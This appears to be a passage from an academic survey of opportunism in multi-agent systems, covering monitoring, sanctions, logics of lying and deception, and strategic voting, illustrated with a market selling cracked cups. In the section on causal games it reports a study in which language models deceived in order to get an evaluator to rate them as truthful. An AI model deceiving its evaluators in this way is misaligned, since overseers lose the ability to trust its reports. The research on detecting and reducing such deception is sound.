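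When no available monitor is good enough, the manager can change the norm. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, show how to replace a norm with one that the monitor can enforce perfectly and that misses as few violations of the original as possible. Suppose the speed limit is 60 miles per hour but a camera can only tell whether a car is going faster than 70. The camera can enforce a limit of 70, but drivers going between 60 and 70 go undetected. Criado and Such object that changing the norm is not always possible, since an online marketplace cannot rewrite trading law to suit its monitors. But it can add a rule of its own, such as the signed note, if the law allows it.

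### What monitoring costs

Luo assigns a cost to checking each statement and defines the cost of checking a set of statements as the sum. To reduce this total, the monitor can skip any statement that follows from another on its list, and it should check the rest in order of increasing cost, stopping at the first false one.

Suppose it costs 1 to look in the cash box, 2 to find out who has the cup and 10 to test the cup for cracks. Checking everything costs 13. If each statement is true with probability one half, independently of the others, the monitor makes the second check half of the time and the third a quarter of the time:

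```
cheapest first:         1 + 2/2 + 10/4  =   4.5
most expensive first:  10 + 2/2 +  1/4  =  11.25
```

Luo proves that checking the statements in order of increasing cost has the lowest expected cost when each is as likely to be true as false. In a real market, the probabilities will differ. Suppose that 99 per cent of the cups on a stall change hands, the seller is paid for 99 per cent, and 5 per cent are cracked, all independently. The average cost of Luo's order is then about 12.8, compared with about 10.1 for checking for cracks first, because the other two checks rarely find a false statement. The best order ranks the statements by cost divided by the probability of being false, smallest first.

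Leaving out statements that follow from others can also raise the cost. Suppose every leaking cup has a visible line in the glaze, half of all cups have such a line, and looking for the line costs 1 while testing for a leak costs 10. Since a leak implies a line, Luo's method leaves out the check for a line and costs 10 every time. Looking first and testing only the cups with a line costs 1 + 10/2 = 6 on average.

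The formal definition of what to leave out has a further problem. Luo keeps the largest set of statements in which none implies another. If a receipt proves both that the buyer has the cup and that the seller has the money, this set consists of those two facts and omits the receipt, even though the two facts do not prove that there is a receipt. The monitor should instead keep the statements that do not follow from any others.

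The cheapest-first order also assumes that the monitor can choose when to make each check. Without a record, it cannot check in the evening what was in the cash box that morning. Knowing the cost of individual checks is also not enough for a manager to decide which equipment to buy. *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, by Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, examines that decision for a system with a limited budget, where each possible monitor covers part of the system and has its own price.

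### Honest mistakes and lawful harm

Even a perfect monitor would not find exactly the cases that the full definition covers. Suppose the market bans all sales of cracked cups and the sellers care about money:

| Case | Opportunism by the full definition | Opportunism by the monitor's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Seller hides the crack from a buyer who wants to drink from the cup | Yes | Yes |
| Seller has not noticed the crack | No | Yes |
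| Seller points out the crack and the buyer takes the cup anyway | No | Yes |
| Buyer wants an ornament | No | Yes |
| Seller overcharges for a sound cup, and the buyer does not know the usual price | Yes | No |

Luo defends the treatment of accidents as a practical assumption, likening it to assuming that a speeding driver is speeding on purpose. The comparison makes the assumption seem more reasonable than it is, because a driver has a speedometer, while a seller may not know that a cup is cracked. But ignoring the seller's state of mind has the advantage of giving him a reason to test his cups, since ignorance excused him under the full definition and no longer does.

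The last row shows the opposite error. The buyer loses money because the seller knows something that she does not, but no norm forbids high prices, so the monitor has nothing to detect. For the same reason, it does not flag the potter who wins customers with a secret glaze, whom the full definition wrongly treated like a cheat. Both results depend on how well the manager has written her norms. Williamson was worried about partners who exploit gaps in a contract, and the monitor would not flag a seller who exploits a gap in the market's rules.

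## Removing opportunism with rules and sanctions

Once the manager can find out who sold a broken cup, she has to decide what happens to the seller. Disclosure stops a seller from exploiting the buyer's ignorance, while a sanction leaves him able to sell the cup but gives him a reason to prefer keeping it.

### Making an action impossible or making it costly

Early research on rules for artificial agents mostly studied restrictions on their actions. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied "social laws" that a designer fixes before the system starts running, with mobile robots as an example. If every robot keeps to the right, the robots can avoid collisions without a central controller or constant negotiation. This works if the programmers build the law into the robots, but an agent with its own aims, such as a seller, may break it. Tennenholtz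 (1998) therefore studied stable social laws, which restrict agents' actions so that deviating would be irrational.

Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish regimentation from enforcement. Regimentation deletes the transitions that lead to a violation. Enforcement keeps them but changes the payoffs so that agents would be worse off if they violated the norm. The manager could regiment a ban on leaking cups by making every sale go through a counter where a clerk fills the cup with water. Nobody could then sell a leaking cup, even to a buyer who wanted an ornament. Regimentation is not always possible. A library, for example, can't stop borrowers from keeping books too long, so it has to fine them.

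### How a norm changes the seller's choice

Luo writes an enforcement norm as a pair (φ, SA), where φ is a statement about basic facts and SA is a set of facts that serve as sanctions. Whenever the system reaches a state where φ is true, the sanctions become true, whichever action led there. In the cup example, the norm could be (m ∧ h, {fine}), which means that the seller pays a fine if the seller has the money and the buyer owns a broken cup. The sanction can also be a reward, such as a payment to sellers who keep their broken cups, although this would give sellers a reason to break cups.

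Because φ contains only basic facts, it cannot include what the buyer knows. The norm therefore also punishes a seller who has shown the buyer the crack. If the market uses signed notes to record that the buyer knows about the crack, the manager can limit the fine to sales without a note.

A more serious problem is that the published update fines honest sellers as much as dishonest ones. To make sure that agents know about the sanction, Luo also adds it to every state that some agent cannot distinguish from a state where φ is true. In the cup example, φ is true in s3, where the buyer owns a broken cup. She cannot distinguish s3 from s4, where she owns a sound cup, so the update adds the fine to s4 too. Honest sellers who fear the fine enough then stop trading. Luo's worked example contains only a broken cup, so the problem does not appear there. Adding the sanction only where φ is true corrects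 the rule, and all agents still know that φ brings a fine. The examples below use this corrected version.

A norm eliminates an opportunistic action if the action is no longer among the agent's rational alternatives after the update. The table shows three sellers who each know that the cup is broken. They all care about money, their good name and not paying a fine, but rank them differently. As before, a 1 means a value is satisfied, and the most important value comes first.

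| Seller's values, most important first | Keep the cup | Sell, no norm | Sell, with the norm | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine, money, good name | 101 | 110 | 010 | Sells without the norm, keeps with it |
| Good name, money, no fine | 101 | 011 | 010 | Keeps either way |
| Money, no fine, good name | 011 | 110 | 100 | Sells either way |

The norm changes only the first seller's choice. Because the sellers' values are ordered, a penalty deters a seller only if it affects something he ranks above his gain, and the third seller ranks money first.

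The fine would more naturally take his money away, but Luo's norms can only add facts, so they cannot make "the seller has the money" false. Even if they could, a fine would not deter every seller. A seller who is closing his stall might care first about emptying it and second about money. Selling his last cup satisfies both values (11), and keeping it satisfies neither (00). If the manager takes back the whole price, the stall is still empty (10), so he sells. To deter him, she has to prevent him from emptying the stall or threaten something he values even more.

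The manager could make the seller take the cup back as well as return the money. Grossi and colleagues discuss rules of this kind, under which an action stands only if its result is acceptable. In one of their examples, the system lets a player throw a die but cancels the throw if it shows a six. If the manager cancels the sale of a leaking cup, the seller is exactly where he started (00). He is then indifferent between selling and keeping the cup, so selling is still a rational alternative under Luo's strict test. Any further penalty would change that, even one that affects only his least important value.

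Grossi and colleagues also warn that very high sanctions leave nothing to deter further violations. In Luo's model this can happen with any sanction, because a fine is a single fact that is either true or false. Suppose a seller sells a cup without noticing a crack in it and pays a fine. If he then sells other broken cups on purpose, the same fact cannot become true again, so he pays nothing more for those sales. The manager needs a separate sanction for each sale.

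### When the manager does not know what people value

Luo judges a norm by the same criterion as a disclosure. The norm succeeds if none of the seller's rational alternatives is opportunistic afterwards. A norm can meet this criterion without deterring anyone. If the manager compensates the buyer with something she values more than an unbroken cup, the seller may go on selling broken cups, but each sale leaves the buyer better off and so is no longer opportunistic.

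A norm can also create opportunism, a risk that Luo mentions without giving an example. For example, a man and a woman share the takings of a stall. He cares most about money, and she cares most about not paying fines. He knows that a cup is cracked and that she is unaware of it. Without a norm, selling the cup would benefit them both, so the sale would not be opportunistic towards her. If the manager fines both partners for such a sale, the man still sells the cup for the money. The sale is now opportunistic towards the woman, because it demotes the value that matters most to her and she doesn't foresee this.

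Like a disclosure, a norm has to work for every combination of values that the agents might hold. If some sellers fear losing their licence and others fear public criticism, the manager can threaten all of them with both sanctions. A seller is deterred if avoiding at least one sanction matters more to him than his gain, and adding other sanctions does not weaken this effect unless a seller welcomes them. For example, a seller who wanted notoriety above all else might sell a broken cup to get his name on a list of offenders. Heavier sanctions also fall on sellers who have made honest mistakes.

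Uncertainty about what the buyer wants is harder to deal with. Suppose a stall has one cracked cup and one with a faded glaze. Selling the cracked cup harms a buyer who wants to drink from it, and selling the faded one harms a buyer who wants an ornament. If the manager fines both sales, she protects both kinds of buyer but also prevents them from buying the cup that suits them. She could instead fine the seller only when a buyer complains, which uses the buyer's knowledge of what she wants. However, a buyer who has dropped her cup could then blame the seller.

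Luo notes that information about the agents' preferences emerges only slowly, as the system runs. The manager could therefore begin with mild sanctions and add others if sellers keep selling broken cups.

### A fine that changes the equilibrium

One seller's best choice may depend on what other sellers do. In *Normative System Games*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) treat a norm as a set of forbidden transitions and let each agent choose whether to comply. In their example, two agents share a resource that only one can hold at a time, and the norm requires the holder to pass it on. Each agent has a list of goals in order of importance. The numbers show how far up their lists agents 1 and 2 move compared with having no norm.

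| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 defects | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents are better off if both comply, but each would do even better by keeping the resource while the other passes it on. Full compliance is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The norm needs a sanction, but we cannot calculate how large it must be from these numbers, because they only rank the outcomes for each agent.

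Suppose two sellers play a game in which each earns 10 a day if both are honest. A seller who cheats by selling broken cups earns an extra 6, but disappointed customers then avoid the market, which costs each seller 4.

| Choices | Earnings without a fine | Earnings with a fine of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only the first cheats | 12, 6 | 9, 6 |
| Only the second cheats | 6, 12 | 6, 9 |
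| Both cheat | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |

Without a fine, a seller earns 2 more by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and earn 8 instead of the 10 they would earn if both were honest. With a fine of 3, cheating leaves a seller 1 worse off, so both are honest. Nobody pays the fine in this equilibrium, and both sellers would vote to introduce it.

So far, the manager catches every seller who cheats. If she catches a cheating seller with probability p and fines him F, he pays pF on average. To deter a seller who cares only about his average earnings, pF must be greater than 2, so F must be greater than 2/p.

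| Probability of catching a cheat | Fine must be more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 1% | 200 |

Large fines can make up for having few inspectors only if sellers can pay them. A seller who owns only 50 cannot pay a fine of 200, so to deter him the manager has to catch cheats more than 4 per cent of the time.

Mistaken fines make the problem worse. If honest sellers are fined with probability q, honesty lowers a seller's average fine by only (p − q)F, so F must be greater than 2/(p − q). Suppose the manager fines 10 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest sellers. The fine must then be more than 40, and an honest seller pays at least 2 a day on average. If she fines 9 per cent of honest sellers, the fine must be more than 200, and an honest seller pays at least 18 a day on average. He earns only 10, so he would do better to leave the market.

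In Luo's model, as in the earlier example of the unseen inspector, selling remains a rational alternative under any sanction the seller might escape. When the seller cannot tell whether an inspector is watching, the published update hides this problem by adding the fine in both cases, as though the manager caught every violation.

### Inspectors with their own interests

Someone also has to impose the sanctions. Grossi and colleagues model an enforcer who sees what another agent did and then chooses whether to punish or reward him. The enforcer may fail to do her job, so the designer needs another norm to govern her.

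Suppose a seller who cheats gains 2 if the inspector stays at home and pays a fine F, greater than 2, if she visits. A visit costs her 1, and she receives a bounty of 5 for catching him cheating. If he always cheated, she would always visit, so he would do better to be honest, but if he were always honest, she would stay at home, so he would do better to cheat. In any equilibrium, therefore, both must choose at random.

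In the random equilibrium, the inspector visits with probability 2/F, which makes cheating and honesty equally good for the seller. The seller cheats with probability 1/5, because the inspector's average bounty then just covers the cost of a visit. If the manager doubles the fine F from 10 to 20, the inspector visits 10 per cent of the time instead of 20, and the seller still cheats 20 per cent of the time. Doubling the bounty to 10 would halve the cheating. A larger fine reduces cheating only if the manager can commit the inspector to a fixed rate of visits, as the earlier calculation assumed.

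### Designing a whole set of norms

In *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, Bulling and Dastani combine norms with mechanism design from economics. Each norm has one rule that defines which facts count as a violation, such as parking without paying, and another that attaches a sanction, such as a fine of 50 euros. A sanction can make facts false as well as true, so it can take a seller's money away.

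In the model, several agents act at the same time, each following a strategy that specifies what to do in every state. Agents have preferences over whole runs of the system, expressed as formulas of temporal logic such as "the seller eventually has the money". The designer specifies which runs are acceptable for each combination of preferences. A set of norms implements this specification in Nash equilibrium if, for every admissible combination, every equilibrium under the norms leads to an acceptable run.

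This definition has a loophole, because a set of norms that leaves no equilibrium satisfies it automatically. The model does not allow random strategies, so the game between the seller and the inspector has no equilibrium. The norms would therefore count as implementing honesty, even though a seller who can choose at random cheats a fifth of the time.

The paper's definition also turns many fines into regimentation. It first adds the sanctions to the states and then allows only those actions whose original results are among the new states. Parking without paying originally leads to a state where the car is parked and there is no fine. But the update has replaced that state with one where there is a fine, so the driver can no longer park without paying. To represent a fine that a driver can choose to risk, we must work out the result of the action first and then add the sanction.

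Bulling and Dastani prove that checking whether a given set of norms implements a specification is Π₂ᴾ-complete, and that deciding whether any suitable set exists is Σ₃ᴾ-complete. These classes belong to the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP, and computer scientists believe their hardest problems are harder than those in NP. To show that a set of norms fails, we must find a combination of strategies that leads to a bad run and show that no agent could gain by deviating from it. Looking for a suitable set of norms adds another search. Their longer 2016 article, *Norm-based mechanism design*, also places the problems at the second and third levels of the hierarchy, and adds a programming language for building such systems.

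The corresponding problems in Ågotnes and colleagues' *Normative System Games* are easier. Checking a given norm takes polynomial time, and deciding whether a suitable one exists is NP-complete. This is partly because each agent only chooses whether to comply, and partly because the paper requires only that full compliance be an equilibrium, so there may be other, worse equilibria. A manager who used this weaker standard could not be sure that her sellers would all comply.

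*Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* studies norms for both standards, those that create an equilibrium with the desired behaviour and those that rule out the undesirable equilibria. It also looks for the norms with the lowest cost. Some costs arise once, when the designer introduces a restriction, and others arise every time the restriction applies. In the market, buying a machine that tests cups for leaks is a one-time cost, while paying a clerk for each test is a recurring one.

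Norms can also have more complex conditions without becoming much harder to find in theory. In *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, Galimullin and Kuijer study laws that allow an action only under conditions written in ATL, a logic for describing what groups of agents can bring about. They show that finding such laws is NP-complete, as it is for laws with simple true-or-false conditions. The manager could use such a law to forbid the sale of a cup unless the buyer has a way to get her money back. But standard ATL has no operator for knowledge, so the manager could not write a law in it that allows the sale only if the buyer knows about the crack.

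## Lying and deception: gaining from false beliefs

The seller of a cracked cup can leave the buyer unsure whether it is sound by not mentioning the crack, or may convince her that it is sound by saying so. Williamson's guile includes both, but the logic of knowledge can represent only the unsure buyer, because the convinced buyer's belief is false and only true things can be known.

### From knowledge to belief

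Logicians can model a truthful announcement by deleting every state in which it is false. In *On the Logic of Lying* (2012), van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues show that this does not work for lies. A lie is false in the actual state, so the actual state would be deleted too.

A logic of belief lets agents rule out the actual state. Agent i believes φ, written B_i φ, if φ is true in every state that i considers possible, as with knowledge. But the accessibility relation no longer has to be reflexive. In each state, the agent only has to consider at least one state possible, which keeps her beliefs consistent. She still knows what she believes and what she doesn't. Logicians call this system KD45.

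The relation no longer has to be symmetric either, so we draw it with arrows instead of plain links. If the buyer is convinced that the cup is sound, an arrow leads from s1 (broken) to s2 (sound), but none leads back.

### How a lie changes what the buyer believes

Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, classifies announcements by what the speaker believes. When agent a announces p, there are three possibilities:

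| What the speaker believes | Type of announcement |
|---|---|
| B_a p | Truthful |
| B_a ¬p | Lying |
| Neither | Bluffing |

Whether a speaker is lying about p depends on what he believes, not on whether p is true. A seller who says that the cup is sound because he has not noticed the crack is truthful but mistaken. If he wrongly thinks that a sound cup is cracked and says that it is sound, he is lying, although his statement is true. This follows Augustine, who judged liars by what they had in mind. Augustine also required an intention to deceive, which van Ditmarsch leaves out of the logic.

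All three types of announcement have the same effect on a trusting hearer. She keeps only the arrows that lead to states in which the speaker believes what he said, while the speaker's own arrows stay as they were:

```
s R'_hearer t    if and only if   s R_hearer t  and  B_speaker φ is true at t
s R'_speaker t   if and only if   s R_speaker t
```

Suppose the cup is broken and the seller says that it is sound.

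| State | Seller considers possible | Buyer, before the lie | Buyer, after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1: broken (actual) | s1 | s1, s2 | s2 |
| s2: sound | s2 | s1, s2 | s2 |

At s1 the buyer now believes that the cup is sound. She also believes that the seller thinks so, because he does in s2. The seller still believes that the cup is broken, and he believes that his lie has convinced her.

The version by van Ditmarsch and colleagues is simpler, because the speaker is an outside observer and everyone in the model believes him. It cannot represent a seller who is one of the agents, since the lie would also remove his own arrow to s1 and leave him with no state that he considers possible.

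The lie also changes what the buyer will do. Suppose she can accept or decline, with the same values as in the discussion of disclosure. If the seller stays silent, neither choice dominates the other, so the model cannot predict whether she will accept. After the lie, she considers only the sound cup possible, so accepting dominates declining. The model therefore predicts that she will accept, which leaves her with a broken cup.

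Luo counts lying and deceit as forms of opportunism, and the definition covers this sale because a buyer who wrongly thinks the cup is sound does not know that she will lose. If we replace knowledge with belief in the definition, however, we can no longer shorten it by dropping the requirement that the seller really gains and the buyer really loses. That requirement was redundant when the seller had to know that he would gain and she would lose, but he can believe this and be wrong.

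### When the buyer already believes the opposite

Now suppose that the buyer already believes that the cup is broken, so her only arrow from s1 leads back to s1. If the seller tells her that it is sound, the update removes this arrow and she has none left. Since a belief only has to be true in every state that she considers possible, she now believes everything, including that the cup is both broken and sound. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that this happens in exactly one situation:

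```
[‡φ] B_i ⊥   ↔   B_i ¬φ
```

Here ‡φ is an announcement of φ that agents believe whether or not it is true, and ⊥ is a contradiction. An agent's beliefs become inconsistent if and only if she already believed that φ was false. In Luo's theory of choice, such a buyer has no rational alternatives, because every action dominates every other. She considers no state possible in which the dominating action would turn out worse.

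Van Ditmarsch therefore also models two other kinds of hearer. A sceptical hearer rejects any announcement that contradicts her beliefs, while a revising hearer accepts it and gives up the conflicting beliefs. To model revision, we rank the states she has not ruled out from most to least plausible in her view. She believes what is true in the most plausible states, and new information can change the ranking.

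The choice between these hearers matters when the manager tries to protect buyers by telling them the truth. Suppose a buyer is unsure at first, trusts the seller and the manager equally, and hears from both.

| Type of buyer | Manager tells the truth, then the seller lies | Seller lies, then the manager tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Believes everything she hears | Inconsistent beliefs | Inconsistent beliefs |
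| Sceptical | Believes the cup is broken | Believes the cup is sound |
| Revising | Believes the cup is sound | Believes the cup is broken |

The manager's disclosure protects a sceptical buyer only if it comes before any lie, and a revising buyer only if it comes after every lie. The order did not matter in the logic of knowledge, where nobody could lie. One remedy is to show the buyer the crack instead of describing it. She then rules out the possibility that the cup is sound, and no later lie can persuade her otherwise.

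### Lies that come true

A lie can become true because somebody believes it. *True lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) studies such announcements. Suppose the seller of the broken cup tells an unsure buyer, "The cup is sound, or at least you think it is." Both halves are false when he says it. The statement is true in s2 but not in s1, so she now considers only s2 possible and believes that the cup is sound. Her belief makes the second half true, and therefore the whole statement. If the manager's rules banned only statements that are false after the sale, this seller would not have broken them.

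A liar can also use a lie to get information. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch analyses, Anne and Bill each privately hear a natural number, which may be 0. Both know that the two numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3.

1. Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number. This tells him that she does not have 0, since she would then know that he had 1.
2. Bill says that he knows Anne's number. This is a lie, because she could have 2 or 4.
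3. Anne thinks that Bill has either 1 or 3. If he had 1, he could now rule out 0 and would know that she had 2. If he had 3, he would not know her number. She believes him, concludes that he has 1, and says that she knows his number.
4. Bill works out that she has 2. If she had 4, he would have 3 or 5, and in neither case could he know her number, so she would have recognised the lie.

Bill's claim to know Anne's number has become true. He has gained from her false belief, although she has lost nothing except her secret.

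### Games in which everyone expects lies

Buyers who know that sellers lie will not simply believe them. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues study this in a simplified version of Liar's Dice, played with a coin. Two players each stake one euro, the first on heads and the second on tails. The first player tosses the coin and looks at it without showing it. If she says "tails", she loses her euro. If she says "heads", she adds another euro, and the second player either gives up his stake or adds a euro and challenges her. After a challenge, the coin decides who wins.

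Two of the first player's strategies are worth considering. The table shows her average winnings in euros.

| First player | Second player gives up | Second player challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Tells the truth | 0 | 1/2 |

In equilibrium, she always says "heads" when the coin shows heads, and lies a third of the time when it shows tails. He challenges two thirds of the time. She wins 1/3 of a euro per round on average. If she could not look at the coin, she would win nothing on average, so her private information is worth 1/3 of a euro per round.

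Van Ditmarsch and colleagues calculate that the first player would win only 1/6 per round against this opponent if she always told the truth. But their payoff table gives 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as she wins by lying. Lying benefits her through its effect on the second player. If he knew that she never lied, he would always give up when she said "heads", and she would win nothing on average. They also say that he can expect to catch her lying in a sixth of all rounds. She lies in a sixth of rounds, but he challenges only two thirds of the time, so he catches her in a ninth.

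In van Ditmarsch and colleagues' logical model of the game, nobody is deceived, because the second player still considers both results possible after hearing "heads". But he should raise his probability of heads from 1/2 to 3/4. The researchers acknowledge that their logic is too crude to show this change and suggest adding probabilities. The same problem arises in a market where some sellers lie. A buyer who hears "it's sound" may become slightly more confident without being convinced, and that can decide whether she buys.

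### Definitions of dishonesty and the effect on the victim

Other logicians have concentrated on the speaker. Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and BS*, gives a simple definition in the logic of knowledge, on which A lies about p if A utters p and knows that p is false:

```
utters_A(p)  ∧  K_A ¬p
```

The logic of knowledge can therefore represent a liar but not the person he deceives. It also cannot represent a liar who says something true by mistake, because every lie is false by this definition.

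Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2010), in *A logical account of lying*, use belief and intention, and distinguish offensive from defensive lies by the speaker's intention. A seller might lie offensively to make a sale, or defensively to avoid giving a refund. In *A formal account of dishonesty*, Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) also define several kinds of dishonesty that do not require the speaker to say anything he believes to be false:

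- Bullshit is a claim about something on which the speaker has no belief either way, such as a seller's assurance about a cup that he has never inspected. Van Ditmarsch calls this bluffing.
- Withholding information means keeping quiet about something so that the other person does not find out.
- A half-truth is a true statement that the speaker makes in order to suggest something false.

Luo objects that this work covers only the speaker's communication and state of mind, not what happens to the hearer. A speaker may intend the hearer to believe him, but he has still lied if she doesn't. The logic of van Ditmarsch and colleagues describes how her beliefs change, but not whether the change leaves her worse off. Of these definitions, only that of opportunism requires the hearer to lose something. Suppose a seller tells a hesitant customer that a sound cup is his last one, although he has a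 boxful under the table. She buys it and is happy with it. He has lied and she has believed him, but the sale is not opportunistic because she has lost nothing.

### Deception in causal games

When the speaker or hearer is an AI system, it can be difficult to say what it believes. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, therefore defines deception through behaviour. It uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events, decisions and payoffs influence one another. We can use these diagrams to ask what an agent would have done if something had been different. In the paper's definition, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to act on a false belief that the first agent does not hold.

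One way to test for belief and intention is to compare what an agent does with what would have happened otherwise. Under this test, an agent believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would act differently after observing that φ is false. It intends an outcome if the outcome explains its choice, meaning that some alternative would have served it just as well had the outcome been guaranteed.

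To apply this to the cup, suppose that half of all cups are broken, and that, as before, a cup costs 10 and is worth 15 to the buyer if sound and nothing if broken. Without any assurance she declines, because a cup is worth only 7.5 to her on average. But only one in ten sellers of broken cups lies about them, while every seller of a sound cup says that it is sound. If a seller assures her that a cup is sound, the probability that it is sound is therefore 0.5/0.55, or about 91 per cent. The cup is then worth about 13.6 to her, so she buys it. The seller of a broken cup has these payoffs:

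| Seller of a broken cup | Buyer decides for herself | Buyer is certain to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Says "it's sound" | 10 | 10 |
| Says nothing | 0 | 10 |

If the buyer were certain to buy the cup, the seller could say nothing and earn just as much. He therefore lies to make her buy it, which meets the test for intention. She buys it, as she would if she had seen that it was sound, but she would have declined if she had seen the crack. By the test for belief, she believes that the cup is sound. This is false, and the seller does not believe it himself, so he has deceived her.

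The test for belief is less convincing when the buyer knowingly takes a risk. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of cups are sound and no seller says anything. A cup is then worth 12 to her on average, so she buys it, knowing that one in five is broken. By the test, she still believes that her cup is sound, because she would also have bought it if she had checked and found it sound. The seller has also intentionally caused the purchase by staying silent, since if she had been certain to buy, he would have earned just as much by pointing out the crack. He has exploited her ignorance, but it seems wrong to say that he has given her a false belief.

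Researchers can apply the behavioural approach even to systems whose beliefs they cannot inspect. In 2023, Ward and colleagues tried it on agents trained by reinforcement learning and on language models. One goal that led the language models to deceive was getting an evaluator to rate them as truthful. The researchers also used the causal diagrams to identify incentives to deceive, and reduced deception by changing what the systems were trained to achieve.

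### Exploiting a misunderstanding without causing it

An agent can also gain from a false belief that it did nothing to create. Game theorists model this with hypergames, in which the players have different ideas of what game they are playing. In a first-level hypergame, each player acts on its own view of the game. In a second-level hypergame, one player also knows that the other has misunderstood the game and can take the mistake into account when choosing what to do.

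In *Opportunistic Synthesis in Reactive Games under Information Asymmetry*, a robot gains from knowing that its opponent has a mistaken view of the game. In the worked example, the robot moves around a grid of 25 cells and wants to visit two places, A (worth 200 to it) and B (worth 100). Its opponent tries to stop it but knows only about A. From the starting position, the robot can guarantee reaching A, but it could not guarantee reaching both places if the opponent knew about both. By exploiting the opponent's mistake, it can get an expected value of about 285 out of a possible 300.

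The conventional method used for comparison looks for a strategy certain to complete both tasks, finds none, and gives up with no payoff. A fairer comparison is with the 200 that the robot could secure by visiting A and stopping there. The advantage also depends on a weak opponent, which moves at random once it thinks that it cannot protect A and never infers from the robot's movements that there might be a second target. A market seller's customers would probably learn faster, at least from one another.

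The robot's opponent is already mistaken before the game begins, so the robot does not have to lie, and its behaviour does not meet the definitions of lying. It is deceptive in the sense of Ward and colleagues only if it chooses any of its moves to keep the opponent acting on the mistake, for example by heading towards A for longer than it needs to.

### Silence, misleading truths and lies nobody believes

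The definitions differ most clearly in three variations of the broken cup sale. In the first, the seller says nothing. In the second, he says, "I drank from this cup for years," which is true, but it cracked yesterday. In the third, he says the cup is sound, but the buyer has seen the crack and walks away.

| Case | Lie, according to van Ditmarsch | Category of Sakama and colleagues | Deception, according to Ward and colleagues | Opportunism, according to Luo |
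|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, and she buys | No | Withholding information | Yes, if he stays silent to make her buy | Yes |
| Misleading truth, and she buys | No | Half-truth | Yes, if he says it to make her buy | Yes |
| Lie that she does not believe | Yes | Lie | No | No |

Van Ditmarsch points out that when people expect somebody to act in a certain situation, he can lie by not acting. If everyone knows that the market requires sellers to declare every crack, a buyer will take a seller's silence to mean that there is none. The manager who introduces this rule gives buyers a reason to trust silent sellers, so a seller who breaks it can do more harm than before.

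The misleading truth works only because the buyer draws her own conclusion. To represent this, we can rank the states by how plausible she finds them. Suppose she assumes at first that the cup is new and has no opinion on whether it is sound. She also thinks that people usually throw away cracked cups.

| State | Before he speaks | After he speaks |
|---|---|---|
| New and sound | Most plausible | Ruled out |
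| New and cracked | Most plausible | Ruled out |
| Used and sound | Less plausible | Most plausible |
| Used and cracked (actual) | Least plausible | Less plausible |

Before the seller speaks, the buyer has no belief about whether the cup is sound. Afterwards, she believes that it is, although he has told her only the truth, so a ban on false statements would not stop him. In this model, the manager could also mislead a buyer with a true statement, by telling her how long the seller had used the cup without mentioning the crack. This could not happen in the logic of knowledge, where a true statement can never lead anyone into error.

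If the buyer does not believe the lie, nobody gains or loses anything, so a manager who penalised only opportunism would ignore it. But the seller still has the cup, and the next customer may look at it less carefully. The manager therefore has a reason to penalise the lie itself. That should be easier than detecting opportunism, because she needs to establish only what the seller said and believed about the cup, not what the buyer believed or valued.

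## Strategic voting when voters know little about each other

A voter who fears that her favourite cannot win may vote for her second choice to keep out a candidate she likes even less. Social choice theorists call this manipulation. She misreports her preferences to get a better result, much as a seller might lie about his goods. Whether it works depends on how the others vote, which she seldom knows, so a theory of strategic voting also has to describe what voters know.

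Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that hardly any voting rule prevents manipulation. Their theorem covers rules that turn a profile (one ranking of the candidates from each voter) into a single winner without using chance. Suppose there are at least three candidates, each of them wins under some profile, and voters may submit any ranking. Then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or in at least one profile some voter gets a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. The number of candidates matters because under majority rule with only two, nobody gains by voting for the one she likes less. The theorem need not apply to auctions, because bidders all prefer to pay less and so their preferences are not arbitrary.

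The theorem shows only that such a profile exists. A voter can be in one without knowing it. For example, suppose five people vote by plurality, so the candidate with the most first places wins, and ties go to c. One voter ranks a first, b second and c third, and considers two cases possible.

| How the other four vote | He votes a (sincere) | He votes b | He votes c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two for b, two for c | c wins | b wins | c wins |
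| Two for a, two for c | a wins | c wins | c wins |

Voting for b prevents his worst result in the first case but causes it in the second. If he cannot tell the cases apart, he has no safe manipulation, even if the first case is the actual one.

He may still take the risk. Suppose that b is worth half as much to him as a, and c is worth nothing. Voting for b is better on average if the first case has a probability of more than two thirds. Without probabilities, Luo's theory of choice cannot determine whether he should vote for b. Its strict dominance test does not even rule out voting for c, because each of the other votes might also lead to c's victory.

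### Knowing that a manipulation exists and knowing which one

Samir Chopra, Eric Pacuit and Rohit Parikh applied epistemic logic to this problem in 2004. According to the abstract of their paper, which Chopra reproduced in *Strategic Voting and Election Season Polls* (2012), a voter will not vote strategically unless she knows that she should and knows how to.

Van Ditmarsch, Lang and Saffidine (2013) show in *Strategic voting and the logic of knowledge* that these are different kinds of knowledge. Let M(v) mean that voter i gets a better result by submitting the ranking v than by submitting her sincere ranking.

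```
she knows that some manipulation works:    K_i ∃v M(v)
she knows which manipulation works:        ∃v K_i M(v)
```

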